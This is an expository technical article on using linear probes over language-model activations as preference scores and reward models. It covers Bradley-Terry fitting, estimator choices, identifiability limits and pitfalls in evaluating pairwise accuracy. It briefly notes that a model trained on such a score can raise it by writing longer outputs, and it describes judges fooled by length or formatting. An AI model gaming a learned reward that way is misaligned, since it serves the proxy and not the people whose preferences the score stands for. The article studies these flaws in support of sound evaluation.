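# Linear probes as preference scores for steering and overseeing language model outputs

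## Scoring an output by its projection on a direction

A preference score is a number that predicts how much people will like a language model's output. Researchers compute it from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to predict its next word. They multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, choosing the weights so that outputs people preferred score higher than outputs they rejected. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the output's activations lie along that direction.

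Developers want preference scores because people cannot grade every output of a system with millions of users. The scores also take little extra computation, since the model has often produced the activations already.

### The score and its ingredients

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers called activations, for every token. Researchers represent a text with a vector taken from a chosen layer and token (often the last token, whose vector depends on everything before it) or averaged over tokens. These representations are long. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, joins two vectors from each of six layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, into a list of 30,720 numbers for each output.

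A linear probe is a small model that predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of the coordinates of the text's representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the network without changing it. The weighted sum is the inner product of the representation and the probe's weight vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It equals the signed length of the representation's projection on the direction of the weight vector, times the length of the weight vector.

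The weights come from pairwise preferences. A person sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Each choice gives at most one bit of information (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025, *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*) and doesn't show how much better the chosen output was.

For a prompt x and an output y, let h(x,y) be the representation of the output together with its prompt, and let w be the preference direction, the weight vector of a probe fitted to such choices. The preference score is

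s(x,y) = w · h(x,y)

Suppose that a representation had only three coordinates, and that they stood for usefulness, error and length. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), so that a unit of usefulness adds two points, a unit of error costs one, and a unit of length adds half a point. Two outputs answer the same prompt:

| Output | From usefulness | From error | From length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
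| B = (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A leads by two points, one because it has no error and one because it is longer. A third output, C = (1, 1, 4), contains the same error as B and is twice as long as A. It scores 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, which ties with A. In any weighted sum, enough of a minor quality can make up for a serious fault.

The coordinates of real representations aren't labeled. If a model encodes usefulness, the information is probably spread across many coordinates, and w has to weight them correctly. The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode many high-level concepts as directions, would explain why this can work.

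### From scores to probabilities

People disagree with one another and with themselves, so a useful score should predict how likely a choice is. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. In the textbook account of Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the probability that someone prefers A to B becomes

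P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. In the example the difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model gives A about an 88% chance. Between A and C it predicts an even split. The logistic curve is convenient, but Yao and colleagues note that replacing it with the cumulative normal distribution gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which also depends only on the difference between scores.

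Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 100 to both leaves it at 88%. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the scale. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes this about its own reward model. A score of 3 does not mean "good", and setting a cut-off below which to block outputs requires evidence beyond comparisons. Scores for different prompts may not be comparable either. If a prompt raised the scores of all its outputs by five points, no comparison between two outputs to that prompt would reveal it.

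The size of w affects the predicted probabilities but not the ranking. Doubling every weight, for example, moves the prediction for A from 88% to 98%. Success is usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts ties as half. Because pairwise accuracy depends only on how outputs are ranked, a direction can do well on it and still give poor probabilities.

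### Asking a model for a verdict

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask a language model which output is better, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt contains instructions for judging, the user's question and the candidate outputs, and the model writes a verdict, often with reasons. A developer can change the criteria by editing a sentence in the prompt. But a judge is slower than a probe because it generates its text token by token. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with two judges that work from written criteria, and the probes were more than four times as fast as one and 17 to 21 times as fast as the other.

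A judge's verdict can also differ from what a probe recovers from the same judge's activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the superficially better answer is the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, and probes on the judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that gap can be closed without a probe, since a rule that always picks the shorter answer reaches 79.9%. More telling, the probes still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels.

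On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between assistant replies, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the probes did worse than verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers. The prompts also contained both answers, so the probes' output was a decision about each pair. That makes the results weaker evidence for a method that must score each output alone.

### The reward head as a linear probe

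Most developers who want to score outputs train a reward model, which gives each output a number meant to predict how much people prefer it. They usually start from a language model and replace the layer that turns its final vector into next-token probabilities with one that has a single output. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the result as φᵀe(x,y), where e is the final representation and φ the new layer's weights. Razin and colleagues write ⟨u, h⟩, and Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write hW, where W is a matrix with one column. All three are the inner product w · h. The reward head, the last linear layer of a reward model, is therefore a linear probe, and an ordinary reward model computes a preference score.

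Ordinary training adjusts the head and the network beneath it together, so the network can learn to place preferred outputs further along the head's direction. With a frozen representation, only w can change, so the score has to rely on what the network already computes for other purposes. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) attached a reward head to the same model that writes the answers. They expected its untuned activations to be poorly suited to scoring, so they tuned the model as well.

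In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model reached 66% pairwise accuracy on Anthropic's data, against 62% for a fully fine-tuned reward model. The fine-tuned model was GPT-2, a 2019 model that is weak by later standards, so the result does not establish how frozen and trained representations of equal quality compare.

Many systems fall between the two extremes. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 on 95,017 preference pairs, then froze it and fitted five probes, for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. They ranked outputs by the average of the five probe scores, so the probes read a representation that preference training had already changed. *OR Else* instead left a one-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged and put a small nonlinear network on top, which got 60 to 61% of its own training pairs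 right. When a paper reports results from "frozen" features, it is worth checking what the network had learned before it was frozen and whether the part on top is linear.

There is some reason to think that an output's representation is a good basis for scoring it. Razin and colleagues compared reward heads with a method that derives the reward from the probabilities a model assigns to an output's tokens, training both on the same preferences. The reward heads did better on paraphrased and translated outputs, because their scores depend mainly on the output's representation, and texts with similar meanings can have similar representations even when they share few words. On mathematics and code, which neither had seen in training, the token-based method did as well or better.

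### Origins

Linear rewards predate language models. They come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) approximated rewards by linear functions and identified the lasting problem that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed a true reward of the form w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists features of a situation s and w holds their weights. In their driving example, the features included whether the car had just hit another and whether it was in the middle lane, and the weights expressed how a driver trades these off. They said that they could drive competently but could not write down the weights. People had chosen these features and could name them, whereas a language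 model learns its own.

The probe has a separate history in Alain and Bengio's work on image classifiers. The last layer of these models is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the final representation into a form in which a weighted sum can separate the classes. They fitted probes at earlier layers to see how soon that form appears, and found that the classes become steadily easier to separate linearly with depth.

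*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same arrangement to human preferences. It initialized its reward model as a random linear function of a language model's final embedding and trained it on human choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model to predict the log odds that labellers would judge one summary better than another, then used its output as the reward for further training.

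### Four uses and five assumptions

Reading a score means computing it without changing the model. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe on a frozen model had 61.5% accuracy at picking the reply that a person had preferred. Selecting means sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). Steering means adding a vector, here a multiple of w, to the model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. Training means using the score as a reward and adjusting the model's weights to raise it.

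A scorer used to select among outputs can be small. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark with linear layers of at most 300,000 parameters. The solutions they selected were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best of the conventional reward models they tested, which all had billions of parameters. However, their labels marked whether a solution was correct, which is easier to define than what people prefer, and their score was a weighted average over tokens instead of one inner product.

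Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode a preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the model's output, and that the model relied on the decoded information. Reading requires only the first claim. Steering also requires the second, which high pairwise accuracy does not establish.

Whether the method works comes down to five questions, each of which the three-coordinate example makes concrete.

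1. Does the representation contain what people's preferences depend on? If no combination of coordinates tracked error, no choice of w could penalise it.
2. Is one number per output enough? A and C tie at 3 although one is sound and the other contains an error. Nor can any single number express a circle in which people prefer a first output to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.
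3. Is the relation linear? The fourth unit of length earns as much as the first, whereas readers may welcome some detail and tire of more.
4. Does the direction keep its meaning across contexts? A bonus for length may suit a tutorial and ruin a headline.
5. Does the score stay valid once someone acts on it? A model that trains on this score can raise it by writing longer outputs, whether or not anyone likes them better.

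## How a preference direction is learned from comparisons

The weights (2, −1, 0.5) in the three-coordinate example were assumed. In practice, researchers estimate w from thousands of choices between outputs. They mostly use one of four estimators, which can yield four different directions from the same choices.

### Logistic regression on differences

The most direct estimator puts the linear score into the Bradley-Terry model:

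P(A over B) = σ(w · h_A − w · h_B) = σ(w · (h_A − h_B))

This is ordinary logistic regression whose input is the difference between two representations. Springall proposed a linear Bradley-Terry model of this kind in 1973, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out. Let d_i be the representation of the preferred output in pair i minus that of the rejected one. The best w makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means that it minimises

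L(w) = −Σ log σ(w · d_i)

A computer does this in small steps. Each pair moves w along its d_i, in proportion to the probability, under the current weights, that the person would have made the other choice. In the earlier example, A − B = (0, −1, 2) and A has an 88% chance of being chosen. If the person picks A, the weights move by 0.12 × (0, −1, 2) times the step size. If the person picks B, they move by 0.88 × (0, 1, −2) times the step size, a larger change because B had only a 12% chance. The weight on usefulness stays the same in both cases because A and B are equally useful, so comparing them gives no information about how much usefulness matters.

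The regression has no intercept, so swapping the two outputs flips the sign of the predicted difference. An intercept would act as a bonus for whichever output came first.

According to Sun and colleagues, this model assumes that every output has a fixed utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each output's utility and picks the output with the larger sum. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every pair. This last assumption is strong because it implies that, for equal gaps in utility, people disagree as much about arithmetic as about jokes.

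If some w ranks every training pair correctly, doubling it makes the observed choices even more probable, so no finite w is best. This happens easily when the representation has more coordinates than there are training pairs. Researchers therefore add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, which makes the best w finite.

When annotators rank K outputs at once, developers often split the ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fit the model to those. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this works but uses a large sample less efficiently than fitting the probability of the whole ranking.

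### Logistic regression on single outputs

A second approach ignores the pairing. It labels every preferred output 1 and every rejected output 0, then fits

P(label 1) = σ(w · h + b)

where b is an intercept. Sun and colleagues interpret the result as an estimate of how likely an output is to win against a random rival. Any standard classifier will do, which is much of the appeal.

Labeling the preferred output 1 and the rejected output 0 makes each label depend on what the output was compared with, so a good answer can get a 0 and a poor one a 1. Differences between prompts add more noise. Suppose answers to easy prompts are nearly all good and answers to hard prompts nearly all bad. Each prompt still contributes one 1 and one 0, so most of the variation in quality is unrelated to the labels, and the fit puts too little weight on quality. Regression on differences avoids this because subtraction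 removes whatever the two outputs share.

Label noise explains much of the mixed evidence on which approach works better. Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated annotators and varied how often they erred. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the performance of classifiers of single outputs degraded less as errors increased. Their scorers were small neural networks and decision trees, so the result may not carry over to linear probes.

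Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović compared single-output training with difference training using a linear head, though they also tuned the network beneath it. Single-output training did better on RACE, a reading-comprehension test (56.5% against 54.1%), and difference training did better on HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a passage (50.9% against 46.6%). They suspect that several endings to a passage can be plausible even though only one counts as correct. In that case, labeling the correct ending "better than the alternative" is more accurate than labeling the other ending "bad".

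### Ridge regression on utilities

The third estimator has two stages. The researcher first fits a utility μ_i to each item from its wins and losses, without looking at representations. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the weights, then predicts the utilities from the representations by minimising

Σ (μ_i − w · h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* to study models' own preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities for a pool of 6,000 tasks. They fitted the probe on 4,000 of these tasks, chose the penalty on another 1,000 and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000.

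The first stage needs many comparisons per item. A model can make as many choices as a researcher is willing to pay for, but human preference data are usually far too sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast a public leaderboard, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots (more than 26,000 for each), with a typical reward-model dataset, which has N outputs and N/2 comparisons. Each output in such a dataset appears only once, so a utility fitted to that output alone records little more than one win or loss. The second stage also treats all the fitted utilities as equally reliable, unless the researcher weights them.

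Ridge regression has the advantage that one can see exactly what the penalty does. Take the principal directions of the representations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the representations vary along them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the fitted weight along each of them as

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of items. Without the penalty, a direction with tiny variance can get a huge weight by accident. Suppose that the target has a standard deviation of 1, that there are 10,000 items, and that a certain direction has no true relation to the target. The sample will still show a small chance covariance. If the standard deviation along the direction is 1, the accidental weight is typically about 0.01. If it is 0.01, the accidental weight is about 1, a hundred times larger. Setting λ/n to 0.01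 brings the second weight down to about 0.01 as well and barely changes the first.

When activations barely vary along a direction, an accidental weight of 1 on it adds only about 0.01 to a typical score, so a probe can predict well even if its weight vector w points far from the intended direction. Across thousands of such directions, the errors add up. Emneby and colleagues predicted people's birth years from 4,096 activations of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 names. On an 80/20 split, the unpenalised fit had a squared error of 0.05 on the names it was fitted to and 0.38 on new ones. A ridge fit, which penalises large weights, had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, and no version exists yet for logistic probes.

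### The difference between class means

The simplest estimator involves no optimisation:

w = (average of preferred representations) − (average of rejected representations)

For paired data, this is the average of all the d_i. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses directions of this kind for pain and emotion, and ridge regression for places and dates.

Strengthening the penalty in logistic or ridge regression gradually turns w from the regression solution toward the difference of means. When logistic regression on differences starts from w = 0, it gives every choice a probability of one half, so every pair has equal weight and the first step points along the average d_i. A very strong penalty keeps w near zero and leaves it pointing in that direction. In ridge regression, each weight becomes proportional to its feature's covariance with the target as λ grows. For a target with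 only two values, these covariances are proportional to the difference of means.

The distance between those two ends depends on correlations among the coordinates. Suppose preferred outputs are higher by 1 on the first coordinate, on average, and no different on the second, and that within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). If the classes are normally distributed, the best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts the second coordinate, which cancels some of the noise in the first. Emneby and colleagues note that neuroimaging researchers found the same effect in brain data, where a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal.

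Linear discriminant analysis makes this correction explicitly, by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Guo and colleagues used it in an experiment before building their scorer of mathematical solutions. They averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each solution, reduced the averages to 50 dimensions and classified the solutions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer.

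The four estimators agree when labels are clean, data are plentiful, prompts are similar and the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Real activations, however, are strongly correlated and vary far more in some directions than in others. The difference of means is a reasonable choice when there are few examples, because it doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. With more data, regression can use the correlations and usually predicts better, but its individual weights become harder to interpret. None of these estimators is designed to find the best direction for steering, because they are fit without measuring the effects of changing the activations.

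### A difference probe still scores single outputs

A probe trained on differences might seem to learn something that exists only in the comparison. For a linear probe, this can't be the case:

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

Applying a linear probe to the difference between the representations of A and B gives the score for A minus the score for B, and each score can be computed without the other. Training on differences therefore doesn't help the probe represent circular preferences.

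The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* reported that a probe on differences worked well and a probe on single replies failed, and concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison. The third version withdraws that evidence. With the same features and properly separated test pairs, the single-reply probe ranks 60.8% of pairs correctly and the difference probe 61.5%, a gap that chance could explain. Both probes rank a pair by subtracting one reply's score from the other's, and they differ only in how they are trained.

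The single-reply probe is right only 54.9% of the time when it labels replies one at a time. It does better on pairs partly because subtraction removes most of the effect of the conversation the two replies share.

Testing whether preference depends on how two replies relate to each other requires a nonlinear scorer. The same paper compares a small network that scores each reply separately with one that reads both together. The second did better by 0.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4), which counts as unresolved under a rule fixed before the networks were trained. Two secondary comparisons, on different features and a different version of the model, found no advantage above one point.

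### Layer, token, penalty and features

Besides the estimator, a researcher has to choose which activations to use. Some information is easier to read from some layers than from others, so researchers usually try several layers and keep the best. They must choose without using the test data, or the reported accuracy will be too high. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which fits directions for priorities between values, splits its training data in two and scores each half with directions fitted on the other. It uses these scores to choose the layer and, for its baseline probes, the strength of the penalty.

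The last token is the natural place to read a finished text, and Gilg and colleagues use the end-of-turn token. An average over tokens depends less on a single position but includes the prompt. If two replies differ in length, the shared prompt makes up different shares of the two averages and doesn't cancel exactly. Truncating long inputs can also remove the difference between the replies. Version 2 of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ, so 7.7% of its held-out pairs had two identical members.

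Giving a probe more features doesn't necessarily help. Ouro, the model in that paper, runs its layers four times for each token. The difference probe did no better when it used the activations from all four passes, which gave it 8,192 coordinates instead of 2,048.

Another option is to replace raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The hope is that each dictionary direction stands for something a person can recognise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, built a reward model on such features in three steps:

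1. They counted how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected outputs. They kept the 128 features that leaned most towards preferred outputs and the 128 that leaned most towards rejected ones.
2. They took the inner product of the last token's representation with each of the 256 corresponding directions.
3. They fed the 256 numbers to a small neural network, which turned them into a score.

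The last step makes SparseRM nonlinear. If it were a weighted sum, the whole procedure would reduce to a single preference direction, because a weighted sum of projections is a projection onto one combined direction. The autoencoder's only effect would be to restrict w to combinations of 256 dictionary directions.

With Gemma-2-9B and about 1,000 training pairs per dataset, SparseRM had a pairwise accuracy of 94.4% on one safety dataset, 90.2% on a set of adversarial prompts and 93.6% on questions that invite common misconceptions. It has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 million or more for the fine-tuned reward models it was tested against. However, the autoencoder contributed little to this accuracy. Projections onto random directions reached 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, and a network that used the raw activations matched or slightly beat SparseRM on all three datasets.

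The sparse features helped more when Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter a model's own outputs for further training. Models trained on outputs filtered this way scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than models trained on outputs filtered with the raw-activation scorer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sparse features changing less between the original data and newly generated text. The gains are small enough to need replication.

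They compared training on pairs with training on single labels. On the safety data, Bradley-Terry training, which uses pairs, reached 94.0% accuracy, while training on single labels reached 85.7%. A related pairwise objective, which requires only that the preferred output score higher by a fixed margin, did best of the three on every dataset. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that pairwise training does better with clean labels, since the safety labels probably contain few errors if a scorer can match 94% of them.

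### Steering a judge with a few examples

In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use labelled examples to change the activations of a model that then acts as a judge. They don't fit a w.

The examples, at most 130 per task in the 2025 preprint, are questions about whether a response meets some criterion. The researchers run the model on them and record the output of every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They average each head's output over the examples and use a search procedure to pick the heads whose averages help most on validation examples. To score a new response, they insert the averages at those heads, ask the model whether the response meets the criterion, and take the probability that it answers "Yes" as the score. Unlike preference weights, the averages alter the model's computation, and the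 rest of the network produces the answer from the altered activations.

On RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72.0% as an ordinary judge to 77.2%. With only 12 examples, the method reached 76.1%, while fine-tuning the same model on 130 examples gave 73.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger but now older model, scored 87.6%. On the hardest chat questions, the method did slightly worse than the unmodified judge.

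The largest gains came on PreferenceHack, a benchmark the researchers built themselves. They made incorrect answers longer, put them into lists or gave them a more positive tone, then paired them with correct answers. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the correct answer.

| Scorer | Longer | Reformatted | More positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
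| Classifier on the same model's attention heads | 73.5% | 65.8% | 93.8% |
| Activation Reward Model on the same model | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |

The second row is the closest to a probe in this experiment, and it accounts for most of the improvement. Having 80 labelled examples of the bias evidently mattered more than inserting activations into the judge. Because those examples contained the same bias as the test, the results show how quickly a scorer can adapt to a known flaw, but not that it would resist an unfamiliar one. The method also requires running the judge on every new response, which gives up some of the speed that makes probes attractive.

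### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even a perfect estimator can learn only what the comparisons contain. Suppose that two coordinates stand for quality and length, and that in every compared pair the better output is longer by the same amount. Each difference then has the form (t, t), and its score difference is

w · (t, t) = t × (w_quality + w_length)

The choices determine only the sum of the two weights. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and even (5, −3) predict the same probability for every pair, so they have the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. A penalty on large weights selects the vector with the smallest norm, (1, 1), which gives length half the total weight whether or not length influenced the choices.

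Now suppose people care only about quality, so the true weights are (2, 0). A short, good answer (3, 1) then has a true score of 6, and a long, mediocre one (1, 4) has a true score of 2. Their fitted scores are 4 and 5, so the probe ranks the mediocre answer higher. Adding more pairs of the original kind would never correct this error.

Zhu and colleagues give the general result. They assume that the true reward is linear in a fixed representation and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the estimate, m the number of coordinates and n the number of comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

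‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ)) / n)

The matrix Σ is the average of d_i d_iᵀ over the compared pairs. It changes how the size of the error is measured:

‖v‖_Σ = √(average of (v · d_i)²)

The bound therefore limits the typical error in predicted score differences on pairs like those that people compared. In the example, the error in the weights is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). Its inner product with every difference (t, t) is zero, so its size under Σ is also zero, and the bound holds even though the weights are badly wrong.

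Precision falls gradually as coverage decreases. If outputs differ a tenth as much along one principal direction of Σ as along another, the error bound along the first is ten times as large, and reducing it to match the other takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The constant C also grows quickly with the size of the scores the theory allows, because when one output is so much better that everyone picks it, the choice reveals little about the exact weights.

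Choosing pairs well can help more than collecting additional ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing outputs that differ in ways the earlier pairs cover poorly. The short, good answer and the long, mediocre one form such a pair. The short answer should win 98% of the time if the weights are (2, 0) but only 27% if they are (1, 1), so a handful of comparisons would show which weights fit better.

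Sun and colleagues found something similar in simulations. They generated ten responses to each prompt and had simulated annotators compare only the two that ranked in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the selection of outputs at all. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, and comparing them helped substantially. Such comparisons can also reveal how the overall level of scores differs between prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot. It is less clear whether people can judge an answer about cooking against one about tax law as reliably as a simulated annotator does.

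Poor coverage becomes more serious when someone selects the output with the highest score, because a badly estimated weight can raise an output to the top. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which picking the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. With a cautious rule that lowers each option's estimate where the data are thin, the error shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

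In practice, the fitted direction shifts with the data. Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe five times, each time leaving out one of the five sources of tasks. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed, correlating at 0.93 to 0.99 with the originals. But the cosine between the new and old directions ranged from 0.96 down to 0.71, and a cosine of 0.71 means an angle of about 45 degrees. They also found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences on tasks like those in training, and they do not claim that their direction is the only one.

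## How well frozen representations predict human choices

In the third version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (November 2026), Jan Kirin directly tests whether a linear probe on a frozen model can predict human choices. Kirin used the open model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and human choices between paired conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset. Kirin averaged the model's activations over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the averages in each of 32,000 pairs, and tested it on 8,000 other pairs.

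| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Pick the reply whose representation has the larger norm | 52.9% |
| Regression on length and norms | 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 61.5% |
| Small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately | 64.9% |

The 95% interval for the linear probe is 60.5 to 62.6%, which is clearly better than chance but far too low to rely on for any single reply. A linear probe on the same inputs as the nonlinear network reaches 62.5%, so about one point of the network's advantage comes from its inputs.

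The simple rules serve as baselines because a probe could predict choices well just by measuring length. The linear probe beats the regression on length and norms by 8.6 points, so length alone can't explain its accuracy. It may still use length in subtler ways, such as favouring long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Ruling that out would require a separate test on pairs of equal length, which Kirin did not run.

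### How the first version reached 95%

The first version of the same paper reported 95.2% for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe, on the same model and data. Both numbers came from testing errors. The second version removed these errors but introduced another, which made the linear probe look worse than it was.

The 95.2% accuracy came from the order of the replies. The network took both replies as input together, and a positive score meant it chose the first one. The order was random during training, but in the test the preferred reply always came first. Kirin reran that test and got 94.9% accuracy, which fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped. In 75.8% of pairs, the network chose the first reply in both orders.

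For a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r, the score s(c,r) is the sum of two parts:

content part = ½ [s(c,r) − s(r,c)]

order part = ½ [s(c,r) + s(r,c)]

The order part averaged +1.26. Suppose the content part for some pair is −0.5, which favours the rejected reply. With the preferred reply first, the total is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which is positive, so the test counts a wrong judgment as correct. The content part alone is right in 64.7% of pairs.

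The first version checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. Scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, but this check could not detect a constant added to every score, because adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. The constant also produced a misleading training curve. Accuracy with the preferred reply first peaked at 95% after two passes through the training data and fell to 62% after five, while accuracy averaged over both orders rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3%. A linear probe on differences avoids this error if it has no intercept.

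The linear probe's 84.5% accuracy came from related rows in the training and test data. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference d with one label and its mirror image −d with the other, and the first version split the data by row. Because w · d and w · (−d) have opposite signs, a probe that classifies a training row correctly also classifies its mirror image correctly. If the labels were pure noise, 80% of rows were used for training, and the probe had enough coordinates to fit them all, about 80% of the test rows would have a mirror image in training and be classified correctly. The probe would get about half of the remaining rows right by chance, for a total accuracy of about 90%.

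Splitting by row had the opposite effect on a probe that labelled replies one at a time. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe had learned features specific to each conversation, so it tended to give the test reply the other reply's label. This explains why the probe described earlier was right only 21.75% of the time.

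The second version split the data by pair, which brought the linear probe down to 56.5%. This figure is too low because the test counted ties as errors. In 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, the two inputs were identical, 34 because the full texts were the same and the rest because of the truncation described earlier. The score difference for these pairs was zero, and the test counted only positive differences as correct. Giving ties half credit raises the figure to 60.6%.

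These errors suggest several checks for any claim about pairwise accuracy:

1. If a scorer reads both outputs together, test it in both orders and average the two scores before deciding which output wins. This applies to language models acting as judges too.
2. Keep all rows from one pair on the same side of the split, and preferably all pairs that share a prompt. Wang and colleagues did the latter, grouping their pairs by the user's last question before dividing them.
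3. Treat accuracy far below 50% as a warning. An uninformative scorer should land near chance, so 22% usually points to a fault in the data or the test.
4. Count the pairs that become identical after truncation, and give ties half credit.
5. Run simple rules, such as picking the longer output, on the same test pairs.
6. Look at the number of test pairs. With 8,000, the margin of error is about one point either way. With 1,000 it is about three.

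### Comparisons with trained reward models

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* also used Anthropic's data for the test in which its linear model beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 by 66% to 62%. The linear model was more accurate than Kirin's probe, but the two used different representations, so the result does not show that its method was better. The linear model's representations came from a text-embedding model, which converts texts into vectors so that software can compare their meanings. The paper reports no confidence interval. If the test used 1,000 comparisons, as the paper's other experiments on this dataset did, chance could account for much of the four-point gap between the linear model and GPT-2.

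The paper's description of the comparison also leaves unclear whether the 66% comes from one direction or several. Its main method sorts pairs into five clusters and fits a direction to each. The number of directions matters because the clusters are based on the preferred representation minus the rejected one, so assigning a test pair to a cluster in the same way would require already knowing which output people preferred.

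*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) compared frozen and fine-tuned models under a wider range of conditions. An existing reward model simulated the annotator, with error rates from about 5 to 45%, and training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 pairs. Small neural networks and decision trees trained on frozen representations from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition.

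The same readers compared less favorably with a fine-tuned Gemma-2B. They matched it on harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, they kept up when labels were few or noisy but fell behind as the labels became more accurate and plentiful. This pattern is plausible because a small reader has fewer parameters to fit errors with but can't change the representation when there is more to learn. The readers also trained much faster. On 10,000 samples, the decision trees took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor. However, the readers were nonlinear, and the labels did not come from people.

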